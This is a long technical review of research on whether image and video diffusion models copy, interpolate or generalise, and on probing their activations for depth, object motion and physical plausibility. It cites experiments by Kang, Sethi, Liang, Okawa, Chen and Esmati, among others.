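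Researchers often judge image generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Marion and Wu also found that the distance to the training images was almost the same as the distance to unseen images, even as the model changed from producing new pictures to producing copies. A good FID therefore doesn't show that a model is doing more than copying. They also found that, for part of the training, the generated pictures moved away from the real distribution although the training loss was low. The theories had not led them to expect this, they could not explain it, and they didn't see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

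Their criticism seems right about novelty. None of these theories is about whether a network represents the scene in a picture. But their claim that the memorisation question is largely settled is less secure. They acknowledge that their experiments were small. A rule about when a typical image is memorised also doesn't cover the rare images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Imagen. It also doesn't explain the gradual bias towards training data that Kaiser and Kollmann measured, since a model can have that bias before anyone detects a copy.

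### Interpolation in which space?

All this work bears on the claim that diffusion models "only interpolate", which is indefinite until someone names the space, as the two videos of a rolling ball showed. In symbols, let f(p) be a frame with the ball at position p. Two faint balls and one solid ball come from different operations:

pixel average: (f(p₁) + f(p₂))/2

position average: f((p₁ + p₂)/2)

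The second requires a coordinate for position, or some equivalent way to move the ball without changing it.

Pixel distances between frames can't be used to tell which frame is "in between". Suppose the ball is white, covers A pixels on a black background, and is small enough that the three positions don't overlap. The squared distance from the halfway frame to either original is 2A, because A pixels turn black and A others turn white. A frame with the ball in a far corner is just as far away. The double-exposed average, which shows two faint balls, is much closer, at A/2. Pixel distance therefore places this average between the two originals, rather than the frame with a single ball halfway.

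The frames f(p) for all positions p form a curve in the space of pixel values, and a straight line between two points on the curve leaves it. Kaiser and Kollmann illustrate the same problem with a circle. Their training points lie on the circle, but the average of all the points is at its centre, far from any realistic example. The average of two points a quarter-turn apart also falls inside the circle, at about 71 per cent of the radius from the centre.

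Chen's interpolation follows the curve. This should be easiest when neighbouring examples are close together, as when the ball moves by one pixel between frames and mostly overlaps its old position. If the training set shows the ball only at the far left and the far right, the network can't identify the missing positions from pixel distances and would need some other source of information.

A convolutional network is designed to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. An image it assembles from training patches can therefore contain a ball in a position where no training image had one, even though nothing in the calculation represents the ball's position. This makes a well-formed object in a new place weak evidence of an internal model. The task is harder when a prompt or an earlier frame determines where the ball must be. Experiments on motion are needed to find out how video models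 do this for moving objects, and whether they rely on the most similar training clip.

Nasr and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate a photograph of Barack Obama that anyone would recognise, but the nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, twice the researchers' cutoff for a copy. If the picture is an interpolation, it must interpolate features such as pose, expression and lighting. A sceptic can always look for suitable features after seeing a picture, so researchers can test the claim only if the sceptic names the features in advance.

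Diffusion models do not generally just copy training images or average whole pictures pixel by pixel. The claim that they combine patches of those images is much harder to dismiss, because it closely predicts the output of small convolutional networks and explains how a system can generate an enormous variety of new images without representing anything larger than a patch. For large models with attention, it is still a hypothesis. Refuting it would require evidence that parts of a picture depend on one another in ways that a collection of patches could not produce.

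A sceptic who says instead that the network interpolates in position, speed or size concedes that it handles those quantities in some form. The sceptic can still object that the network may fail outside the range it learned from. For example, a network that can fill in every speed between one and three metres per second may still get five metres per second wrong.

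## Can they recombine what they know and extend a rule?

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested how far video diffusion models can go beyond their training examples. They trained the models from scratch on simulated objects, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. This let them test the models on cases from the same range as the training data (in-distribution), cases outside that range (out-of-distribution), and new combinations of familiar objects (combinatorial generalisation).

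### Speeds and sizes outside the training range

A two-dimensional physics simulator produced three kinds of clip: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling while it moves sideways. Kang and colleagues made training sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips for each. A latent autoencoder, which they had trained beforehand and then kept fixed, compressed the clips. The denoiser received the first three frames, enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest of the 32. To score a clip, the researchers located each ball from its coloured pixels, calculated its speed in every frame and averaged the errors:

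e = (1 / N|T|) Σ_i Σ_t |v_i,t − v̂_i,t|

Here v is the speed in the generated clip, v̂ is the speed in the simulator, N is the number of balls and |T| is the number of frames in which every ball is fully visible.

For constant motion inside the training range, a network with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million clips, had an error of 0.012. The simulator's own clips, measured the same way, had an error of 0.010, so the network had almost no room to improve. Outside the range, the same network's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A network with 90 million weights had out-of-range errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million clips. A network with 456 million weights did no better.

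Kang and colleagues also trained a model on balls moving at 1.0 to 1.25 units and at 3.75 to 4.0, then gave it opening frames of balls moving at speeds in between. The generated balls sped up or slowed down towards the speeds in the training set. When the researchers narrowed the gap, or put some of the missing speeds back without increasing the total number of clips, the model got most of the remaining speeds right. For collisions, it handled gaps in the range of incoming speeds as long as training examples surrounded them.

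### The slow ball that turned round

Kang and colleagues trained a model only on clips of fast balls, with speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. Given the opening frames of a slower ball, it generated one that moved too fast. They then trained another model on the same clips plus their mirror images, so that it saw fast balls going both ways. Given a slow ball rolling to the right, this model sometimes made it reverse and roll left, even though no training clip showed a ball changing direction.

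The researchers concluded that the models generalise in a "case-based" way, meaning that a model imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. To find out what counts as similar, they trained models on pairs of properties that always went together. One model saw only red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, it turned a blue ball in the opening frames into a square, or a red square into a ball. Another saw only small red balls and large blue ones, and in 202 tests it kept the colour and changed the size. Comparing the properties two at a time showed that the models were most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

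The training loss may explain why shape comes last. A ball covers about 79 per cent of the smallest square that encloses it, so drawing one instead of the other gets few pixels wrong, while the wrong colour makes every pixel of the object wrong. But this doesn't explain why size ranks above velocity, since a ball moving at the wrong speed soon ends up in the wrong place entirely.

The reversed ball is also harder to explain as copying from the nearest training case than it seems. If a ball moves right at 1.0, the closest training speed to the right is 2.5, a difference of 1.5, while the closest leftward speed differs by 3.5. A model that copied the case with the nearest velocity would speed the ball up but never reverse it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the mirrored clips were the closest match, but that requires a measure of closeness other than velocity, perhaps distance between the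 compressed codes. Alternatively, the model may not distinguish left from right when the ball starts slowly. Either way, it had not learned that an undisturbed ball keeps its direction.

### Do the models really copy the nearest case?

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared small image models with an imaginary program that always returns the nearest training value. They trained the models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels and gave each model the radius as a number. A generated circle passed if its overlap with the correct circle was at least 90 per cent of their combined area, counting the overlap once. A copy of the 20-pixel circle would therefore pass for a requested radius of 21 but fail for 22, because the overlap would be only (20/22)², or 83 per cent. The models passed up to 24 and failed from 27. At every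 radius outside the training range except 1, they came closer to the correct circle than the nearest training value did, even where they failed.

The models therefore extended the rule a little way and then stopped following it. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. A network with 306 million weights did not extend the rule any further for size, though its average score for position was higher.

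For rotation, the results varied with the random seed. Sethi and colleagues trained ten copies of one network, identical except for the seed, on arrows pointing in every direction except a 90-degree wedge. Four drew arrows throughout the missing wedge with an average error below 2 degrees, three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three had errors above 30. A different design, the convolutional U-Net, scored the same as the program that returns the nearest value. Networks trained on the same data can thus differ in whether they learn a rule that extends beyond it, so a single training run is not enough to draw conclusions about diffusion models in general.

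Compressing the images also affects how well a model extends a rule. When Sethi and colleagues ran diffusion on compressed codes instead of pixels, accuracy on unseen sizes fell from 51.5 to 7.1 per cent. When the network processed the code in 64 pieces instead of 16, accuracy rose to 36.1 per cent. Kang and colleagues checked that their autoencoder could reproduce the simulated clips accurately. But a code can preserve a ball's speed in a form that makes a rule about speed hard to extend, so the code may have caused some of the failure they found.

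### Would a person do better?

Kang and colleagues write that a human who has learned a physical law can easily apply it to new cases. They don't test this in their main text, and the comparison is unfair in one respect. Every clip of a fast ball fits both the rule "balls keep their speed" and the rule "balls move at 2.5 to 4.0", so the training loss is the same for both. A person would choose the first rule because of a lifetime of watching and handling things that move at every speed, and perhaps because of expectations present in infancy. A fair comparison would need people who have seen only fast simulated balls, and there are none.

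The result shows that the network has no built-in bias toward the physicist's rule, at least under this kind of training. This matters because people who argue for internal models often assume that compression will lead a network to the law. The result is weaker evidence about a large model trained on videos of rivers, traffic and football, since the experiments added more clips without making their speeds more varied. But researchers who test such a model no longer control what was in its training data.

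In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) started with Open-Sora, a publicly available video model already trained on a large collection of videos, and taught it one task, generating videos of falling objects. To test it, they filmed 361 real falls. Each video began with a household object hanging from an invisible wire, and the model had to continue from that first frame.

The eight existing models they tested did badly. Some objects floated, changed shape, stayed where they were or moved upwards. The table gives the average distance between the object's position in the generated clip and its position in the real one.

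| Model | Average distance from the real path |
|---|---|
| Sora | 0.174 |
| Kling 1.5 | 0.155 |
| CogVideoX, the best existing model | 0.138 |
| Open-Sora before extra training | 0.175 |
| Open-Sora after 5,000 simulated drops | 0.076 |
| The same, with further training that rewarded correct motion or depth | 0.067 |

Training a model from random weights on the same 5,000 clips produced much worse results. Open-Sora had therefore learned something useful for predicting falls from its earlier training, although it had rarely generated a proper one. This means bad clips are an unreliable guide to what a network has learned. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) also reports that a signal of physical plausibility can be read from inside video models even when their clips break physical laws.

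Open-Sora still did worse beyond its training range. In the simulated drops, objects were 1 to 3 metres from the camera. When Li, Michel and colleagues tested distances up to 5 metres and greater heights than before, the average error in the path rose from 0.036 to 0.044, and the error in the landing time doubled, from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds. They suggest that the model may not have learned a general law combining gravity with perspective. Their formula for the object's vertical position in the picture is

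y(t) = (f / Z)(Y₀ − ½gt²)

where f is the camera's focal length, Z is the distance, Y₀ is the starting height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. But a single picture often leaves an object's size and distance ambiguous. If every training object was within 3 metres, guessing that a new one is close is reasonable, and the landing time will then be wrong even if the model has the right law.

Because of this ambiguity, Li, Michel and colleagues could also test whether a model produces each possible outcome as often as it should. Along one line of sight, an object's height increases steadily with its distance. A fall lasting t seconds starts at a height of ½gt², so if all distances are equally likely, the probability density of a landing time is proportional to t. They trained a model on data of this kind and generated 128 clips from each of 50 starting images. The paths they examined were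 consistent with a real fall from some distance and height, but for all 50 images the landing times didn't follow the predicted distribution. Their statistical test doesn't measure how large a mismatch is, and with this many clips it can detect a moderate one.

### New combinations of familiar things

Kang and colleagues got much better results when the test cases combined familiar objects. They used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Every scene contained a red ball and four of eight other object types, giving 70 possible combinations. They set ten aside for testing, and people judged whether the generated clips looked physically wrong.

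| Network | Combinations in training | Training clips | Abnormal clips, familiar combinations | Abnormal clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million weights | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million weights | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million weights | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million weights | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set already included every pair of object types, so seeing each pair interact was not enough.

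The number of combinations rose along with the number of clips, so the fall from 67 to 10 per cent, often credited to more data, could also be due to more combinations. Sethi and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the total number of images fixed. Models trained on more combinations of colour and shape, with fewer images of each, did better on new combinations. Giving a model more images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain.

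The test with 60 combinations was also fairly easy. Replacing one of the four objects in a held-out scene gives 16 neighbouring combinations. Only nine other combinations were held out, so at least seven of the 16 were in the training set. A model could start from a training scene that differed by one object, but it still had to predict how the new object changed the collisions, with random sizes and positions. Nine times out of ten it produced something that people accepted, which is hard to do by copying a whole clip. In a simpler test, a model that had seen a red ball move while a blue square stood still, and the square move while the ball stood still, correctly generated both moving at once.

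Experiments on still images suggest why combining is easier than extending. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to draw a horizontal and a vertical stripe crossing at a requested point (x, y) on a canvas 32 pixels wide. They left out every image with either coordinate between 13 and 19. When only the requested x was in this band, the model put the horizontal stripe at the right height but misplaced the vertical one, and when both coordinates were in the band, it misplaced both stripes. The model had learned to control the two coordinates separately (a factorised representation), but it couldn't fill in a gap about six pixels wide. Its accuracy fell gradually as the gap widened.

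Liang and colleagues found a likely cause in the activations of a similar model. As expected, the network represented x and y in nearly independent directions. But it also represented different values of x in nearly independent directions, more like overlapping categories than points along a line. A network that represents 12 and 16 this way can combine either with any y, but it has little basis for working out 16 from 12 and 20.

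Liang and colleagues solved the problem with a small change to the training data. They added images of single stripes at every position, including the missing band, and the model then placed both stripes accurately across the whole canvas. A model trained only on single stripes didn't learn to cross them. The model needed to see every value of each factor and a few examples of how the factors combine. This approach also needs fewer examples, because learning each coordinate on its own takes about 2N examples for N positions, while learning every pair separately takes about N². On this canvas, that is 64 instead of 1,024.

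In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a model on images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but included only four of the eight combinations. The model learned those four first, then combinations that differed from a training example in one property, and last the small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two. It got the triangle's shape and size right early, but kept drawing it in red, the more common colour in training, until about the 40th pass through the data.

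The final improvement looked sudden because a picture is correct only if every property is correct. If n abilities each have a probability p of being learned at any step, the probability that the model has learned them all after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a model has a 50 per cent chance of having each of three abilities, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of having all three. If the chance of each rises to 90 per cent, the chance of having all three rises to 73 per cent. Performance on new combinations can therefore jump without a new mechanism.

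Okawa and colleagues also made the model fail. If one value in the label appeared in training only with a small triangle, the model drew small triangles when the label called for small circles, and further training on a missing combination didn't fix this. Kang and colleagues' red balls and blue squares pose the same problem, because the training examples don't show which property should follow which. In the videos, though, the opening frames had already shown the shape.

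### Word order and attribute binding

In text-to-image models, the text encoder can also cause a failed combination. In 2022, Marcus had trouble getting a model to draw a horse riding an astronaut. In 2023, Stable Diffusion XL could still draw much the same fruit and vegetables for "red apples and peppers" as for "red peppers and apples". If the encoder turns two such prompts into nearly the same numbers, no denoiser can draw them differently.

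Okawa and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing text with a short code for shape, colour and size. Sethi and colleagues used numbers and category labels. In both experiments, a small denoiser learned to produce new combinations of colour and shape perfectly, given suitable training data. Because neither experiment used text, any failures must come from the denoiser or its training. For example, asking Sethi and colleagues' models for an unfamiliar position also made them get the object's size wrong, even when the requested size was familiar. These tests mostly involved a single object, or several of the same kind, so they don't show that a denoiser can give two different objects the right colours.

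Clark and Jaini's diffusion classifiers beat CLIP at matching properties to objects. The denoiser must therefore receive some of the information about which property belongs to which object, even in models that make binding errors when they generate images.

Recent generators make fewer of these errors. GenEval, a standard benchmark, has 553 prompts. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) explains that GenEval fills its templates with randomly chosen objects, colours, numbers and positions, so many prompts describe scenes that few people have photographed. According to *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, Nucleus-Image and Qwen-Image both score 0.87 out of 1 overall. On placing one object relative to another, Nucleus-Image scores 0.85, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.34 and FLUX.1 Dev 0.22. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scores 0.84 overall but only 0.61 on giving two objects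 different colours.

These scores refute the claim that image generators can't handle word order or binding at all. They don't show which change caused the improvement, since a newer model may have a better text encoder, more detailed training captions and a larger denoiser. No one outside the company can check how many similar pictures were in the training set.

Harder benchmarks have followed. *FiRe* (2026) describes GenEval++ as less prone to saturation because its prompts combine more conditions. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) uses GenEval2, which includes the prompt "five suitcases under five spotted kangaroos to the right of a green donut". *SANEval* (2026) reports that current systems still struggle to give several objects the right properties and to place them correctly. Okawa and colleagues' formula suggests why long prompts remain difficult. A generator that gets each of eight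 conditions right 95 per cent of the time, independently, gets the whole picture right only 66 per cent of the time.

### Unusual and impossible tools

Benchmarks such as GenEval test whether objects appear as described, but not whether they would work. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 tasks, each paired with the usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that wouldn't. For instance, a heavy hardcover book can crack a walnut, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. When a tool wouldn't work, the correct result was a visible failure, which avoids Marcus's worry that an impossible request has no right answer. People scored whether the tool was used properly and had the right effect. The table gives their scores for prompts that didn't reveal the outcome.

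| Model | Usual tool | Unusual but suitable tool | Unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-2 (images) | 78% | 55% | 51% |
| Sora-2 (video) | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Veo-3.1 (video) | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Wan-2.2 (video) | 51% | 28% | 30% |

The drop is large for every model. Li, Hong and colleagues attribute it to stored patterns such as "hammer and nail", which the models reproduce without breaking them down into properties like rigidity and sharpness. In some clips a book struck a nail and then bent as if it were soft, and in others a walnut cracked before anything pressed on it. Some of the companies have not published their designs, so some of these systems may not be pure diffusion models.

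The scores fit the case-based reading, but they don't measure physics alone. Sora-2's score for including the right objects, with the right properties and arrangement, fell from 83 to 53 per cent with unusual tools, a larger drop than the one in the table. A clip can't correctly show a book cracking a walnut if the book is missing or the wrong size. The prompts that withheld the outcome were also phrased as questions about what would happen, so a model could fail by misreading the question.

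Telling video models the outcome barely changed their results. With unusual tools, Sora-2 scored 46 per cent when the prompt described what should happen and 49 per cent when it didn't, so an inability to predict the outcome can't be the whole problem. A useful control would be to ask for the book resting on the walnut, with no action. A generator that could draw this scene reliably but not the cracking would have trouble with the interaction, while one that couldn't draw the scene would have trouble with the unfamiliar combination of objects.

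## Is there a model of the scene inside the network?

Researchers can record a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and change them while the network runs. This lets them examine the computation more directly than they can by watching the network's output. A clip of a book cracking a walnut doesn't show how the network produced it or, if the clip is bad, which part of the computation went wrong.

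### Reading activations and changing them

To make a probe, a researcher runs a trained network on clips with known contents, such as balls rolling at known speeds, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits a small model that predicts the speed from those activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

ŝ = w·h + b

where ŝ is the predicted speed, w gives each activation a weight and b is a constant. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on new clips, the layer contains information about speed that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers prefer small probes because a large one could work out the speed for itself, and some run control tasks to measure how much a probe learns on its own.

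A probe only finds a correlation, so it can't show whether the network uses the information. Suppose a video diffusion model generates clips of a moving ball, and one layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, that both equal the ball's speed in every clip. The later layers use h₁ to place the ball and ignore h₂. A probe that uses only h₂ would predict the speed perfectly, even though h₂ has no effect on the video.

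An intervention can show whether the network uses an activation. The researcher changes the activation, lets the later layers run as usual and looks at the output. If raising h₁ makes the ball roll faster, the network uses h₁ to set the ball's speed, which no probe could have shown. Raising h₂ changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only h₂ might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use speed at all. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because it rules out only the change that the researcher made.

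### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on images without depth data. They generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 denoising steps. An invented scene has no true depth, so they took labels from two other networks. MiDaS estimates the relative depth of every pixel, and TRACER outlines the object that stands out from the background. After discarding pictures that were offensive, distorted or unsuitable for these labels, they fitted linear probes on 246 pictures and tested them on another 371.

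They scored the foreground probe by its overlap with TRACER's outline,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A is the set of pixels that the probe marks as foreground and B is the set that TRACER marks. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For depth they used the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Foreground overlap, step 5 | Foreground overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
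|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Its latent autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| The denoiser with random weights | not given | 0.30 | not given | 0.95 |

A probe on a large network has so many numbers to work with that it may find accidental patterns, even if the network has learned nothing. Probes did poorly when the network's weights were random, so that explanation is unlikely here.

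At the second step, the probe could already outline the main object, although the half-finished picture still looked like noise. By the fifth step, it could recover the layout of a hotel room, whereas MiDaS failed on the half-finished pictures until step 11. MiDaS was at a disadvantage because it was designed for ordinary images, but the autoencoder's low scores at step 5 are also evidence that the denoiser had turned a noisy code into something from which a weighted sum could extract the layout of the final picture.

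Chen and colleagues then tested whether the denoiser used this information. They took the outline of a foreground object, shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally (the pictures were 512 pixels wide), and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They edited the activations only during the first five denoising steps and kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. Over 1,855 edits, the median overlap between the new picture's foreground and the shifted outline was 0.69. Without an edit it would have been 0.46, because a large object still overlaps its own shifted outline. When they likewise shifted the whole depth map, the median error fell from 1.02 without an edit to 0.63. Edits late in denoising did not move the objects.

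These edits are good evidence that Stable Diffusion uses a map of where the near and far parts of a picture are. They are weaker evidence that it uses distance itself, because shifting a depth map sideways changes where the near region lies but not how near it is. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added a second object to the depth map and moved it farther back. In some of the new pictures the added object blurred, as a distant object would in a photograph focused on something close. In one it also became smaller, but the researchers had already shrunk it in the depth map to keep the perspective right. They had to prepare these edits by hand and did not score them.

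The blanket claim that image generators have no internal model of a scene is therefore false for at least the spatial layout. A still picture doesn't require other information about the scene, such as how fast things are moving, so researchers have to look for that in video models.

### Running a video backwards through the sampler

Probing a video model for physics requires clips known to be possible or impossible, but the model's own clips come without such labels. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Parsa Esmati, Somjit Nath and colleagues used existing videos instead. They compressed each video with the model's autoencoder, then ran the sampler backwards, step by step, from the clean code to noise, recording the activations along the way.

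In the flow-matching form that they use, the network estimates a velocity v, and one forward step of the sampler is

Z_next = Z + Δt·v(Z, t)

Reversing this step exactly requires the velocity at the noisier point Z, which is the point that the researchers are trying to find. They used the velocity at the cleaner point instead:

Z ≈ Z_next − Δt·v(Z_next, t_next)

The dataset with two numbers, +1 and −1, shows how this can go wrong. In the earlier example, the sampler's step from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.25 moved the sample from 0.10 to 0.24, using an estimate of 0.38. At 0.24 the denoiser's estimate is 1.00. Reversing the step with that estimate gives −0.52, which is on the wrong side of zero. Smaller steps reduce the error because the estimate changes less from one step to the next. Esmati and colleagues used 100 steps, and running the recovered noise forwards again reproduced the original video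 with minor artefacts.

They did this with three video diffusion models, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. The videos came from IntPhys and InfLevel, two collections that pair each physically possible event with an impossible one. In the impossible events, an object may vanish behind a screen, change shape while out of view, pass through another object or float without support. At each block of the network (a group of layers), a linear probe classified single clips as possible or impossible. WAN-1.3B's accuracy, measured halfway between noise and clean video and averaged over all blocks, was 81.27 per cent. Accuracy was 71.36 per cent for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a network based on LeCun's JEPA design, and 50 per cent for the autoencoder's code, no better than guessing.

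The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less decisive than it looks, because an average over blocks favours networks whose signal is spread evenly. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed several sizes of V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys alone. Accuracy was close to chance in the first third of the network and then rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent. A network with a third of its blocks at 50 per cent and the rest at 90 would average only 77. WAN's best block reached 88.90 per cent, so the best blocks in the two kinds of network may be about equally accurate.

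The result for diffusion models is still striking, since they were never trained to classify anything. The result also holds for quantities. Esmati and colleagues used Kang and colleagues' simulated clips of a ball flying along a parabola to fit probes for the ball's initial position and speed. The position probes reached an R² of at least 0.99 on all three models, where 1 is perfect. The speed probes reached about 0.99 on CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, and 0.88 on WAN-1.3B.

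However, the probes used activations from the whole clip, including the part after the impossible event. They therefore show that the network registers an impossible event in its input, but not that it would have predicted the possible one. Reading a ball's initial speed from a clip of its entire flight is also easier than inferring it from a few opening frames.

Esmati and colleagues could read plausibility at almost every noise level, with the best block above 76 per cent each time. But they used noise recovered by inversion, which the sampler can turn back into the same clip, so it keeps information that heavy noise in ordinary training would mostly destroy. Their results at high noise are therefore weak evidence that the network can work out the physics of a scene from little information.

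The signal was much weaker on IntPhys 2, a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and more complicated obstructions. Every model scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent. The diffusion models did about as well as the video encoders, which are networks that turn a video into a representation but don't generate video.

### Do the readable blocks matter?

Esmati and colleagues also intervened, but they damaged the activations instead of editing them. They regenerated 180 possible scenes with WAN-1.3B, adding random noise to one block's output at every denoising step. Then they ran each resulting video backwards and used the probe to measure how much less plausible it had become.

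Corruption did the most harm in different blocks from those where plausibility was easiest to read. In WAN, plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of 30, but corrupting blocks 3 to 5 made the largest difference. The earliest blocks mattered most in CogVideoX-2B, and both early and late blocks did in LTX-2B. The researchers suggest that the network establishes the physics in early blocks and that the physics becomes easiest to read in later ones.

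Much of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Every later block depends on the early ones, so noise added early can spoil everything that follows, including shapes and textures. The probe may score a badly spoiled video as implausible for reasons unrelated to physics. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that corrupting a block made the physics worse without noticeably degrading the rest of the video.

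Another test cut the inversion from 100 steps to 20. WAN's recovered noise still reproduced the video with only a mild loss of quality, but the probe's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy, and using a more accurate method with 20 steps restored part of it. The researchers conclude that the physics is a property of the exact path between noise and video. A more cautious reading is that the coarse method puts the network in states slightly different from those it normally passes through, and that these errors hide a delicate signal. On either reading, a poor probe score may reflect the inversion method rather than a lack of information in the network.

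Esmati and colleagues rightly call their results "correlational" and say that linear probes don't imply an explicit representation of physical laws. They have shown that information about physics is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to determine how objects move.

### Could artefacts explain the signal?

A probe that separates possible from impossible clips might be detecting something other than physics. IntPhys reduces this risk because the two clips in a pair differ only at a single breakpoint frame, so the probe can't use colour or texture to tell them apart. If a ball vanished in full view, the probe could still detect the sudden change in pixels without representing that objects persist. But many of the impossible events happen behind a screen, where no sudden change is visible.

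A purely low-level cue should be readable in the first layers. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports something close to this for one video model, where a probe was 69.8 per cent accurate at layer 0 and only 70.1 per cent accurate at its best layer. But in V-JEPA 2, accuracy started near chance, and in the three diffusion models, the first two blocks were usually the worst. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found that physical information was also weakest in the early layers of the diffusion model LTX-Video and two kinds of video encoder. They concluded that this information did not form "a single, uniform capability".

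The 50 per cent score for the autoencoder's code is further evidence against a simple cue. The denoiser receives the video only through this code, so the code must still contain whatever distinguishes an impossible clip, but in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

A study of generated videos found a weaker signal and a clearer risk of artefacts. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) tested CogVideoX-2B on videos from seven other generators. People had rated the videos for physical common sense. The researchers added random noise to each video, ran the denoiser once and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random plausible video above a random implausible one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best layer gave 0.638. The autoencoder's code, with the same level of noise, gave about 0.54.

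The activations mostly grouped the videos by generator. If one generator's videos are more plausible than another's, a probe can score well just by identifying the generator. Tang and colleagues therefore fitted a separate probe for each generator, and some signal remained, with AUCs ranging from 0.534 for Pika's videos to 0.712 for LaVie's. But the signal transferred badly. In a related test, probes had an average AUC of 0.611 on videos from the generator they were fitted to and 0.538 on videos from the others. A probe that detects broken physics should transfer better than that, unless each generator breaks physics in its own way. The probes may instead have learned to detect the particular flicker or warping that accompanies one generator's failures.

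To check whether the probe was only measuring visual quality, the researchers used an automatic score called VQAScore. It predicted plausibility poorly, with an AUC of 0.555, and removing the part of the activations correlated with it hardly changed the probe's result. The researchers call VQAScore a coarse proxy. It was designed to measure how well an image fits its caption, so it might miss a flickering edge.

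Esmati and colleagues suggest that the signal is also weaker because adding random noise takes the video off the path the sampler would follow. But denoisers are trained on randomly noised inputs, so the activations in Tang and colleagues' test are not unnatural. The two experiments also used different videos. It is harder to tell a clumsy generated clip from a slightly better one than to tell a ball that vanishes from one that doesn't, and people's ratings are less reliable than a simulator's labels.

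Tang and colleagues then used the signal to improve videos. They trained a small network to score plausibility from the activations, and during sampling they adjusted the noisy video to raise that score. For CogVideoX-5B, choosing the best-scoring of several unfinished videos barely raised the score on a benchmark of physical plausibility (0.363 to 0.365), but also adjusting the video raised the benchmark score to 0.496. For the larger Wan 2.1-14B, choosing among videos raised the benchmark score from 0.569 to 0.612, and adjusting them brought no further improvement.

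The push changes the noisy video, which is the network's input, so it doesn't prove that the network uses the signal. The verifier could guide the video towards plausibility even if the denoiser made no use of the activations that the verifier read. The gain does show that the signal is useful in practice, at least for some models, and it makes it less likely that the verifier detects only irrelevant artefacts.

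### Representations unlike a physicist's

A network that uses a quantity such as speed may not store it the way a physicist would. Joseph and colleagues tested this in V-JEPA 2 and another encoder, VideoMAE-v2, using clips of a single ball moving in a straight line. They chose encoders because diffusion models spread their computation over many denoising steps, which makes them harder to analyse. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction of motion became readable only about a third of the way through, at the same depth where plausibility did. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, so the network didn't seem to calculate one from the other.

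The code for direction was circular, so similar directions had similar activations. Changing the represented direction required coordinated changes along dozens of dimensions, so a researcher who edited just one could easily have concluded that the network didn't use direction.

Joseph and colleagues also found that the activations for direction and for plausibility occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. They take this as evidence against a physics engine, in which both tasks would draw on the same stored variables. The inference is not very strong, because whether a clip is possible doesn't depend on whether a ball rolls left or right, so even a physics engine might store direction separately from a signal for impossible events. The two tasks did share some components. When the researchers suppressed the local processing of certain attention heads, performance on physics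 and timing became much worse, while recognition of still images hardly changed.

Encoders produce no video, so nobody can check an edit by watching the ball. Brodjian and colleagues checked their edits to direction with a separate probe. This check shows that the edit changed the representation consistently, but not that it would change a prediction.

### Boards and discs that probes can read but not edit

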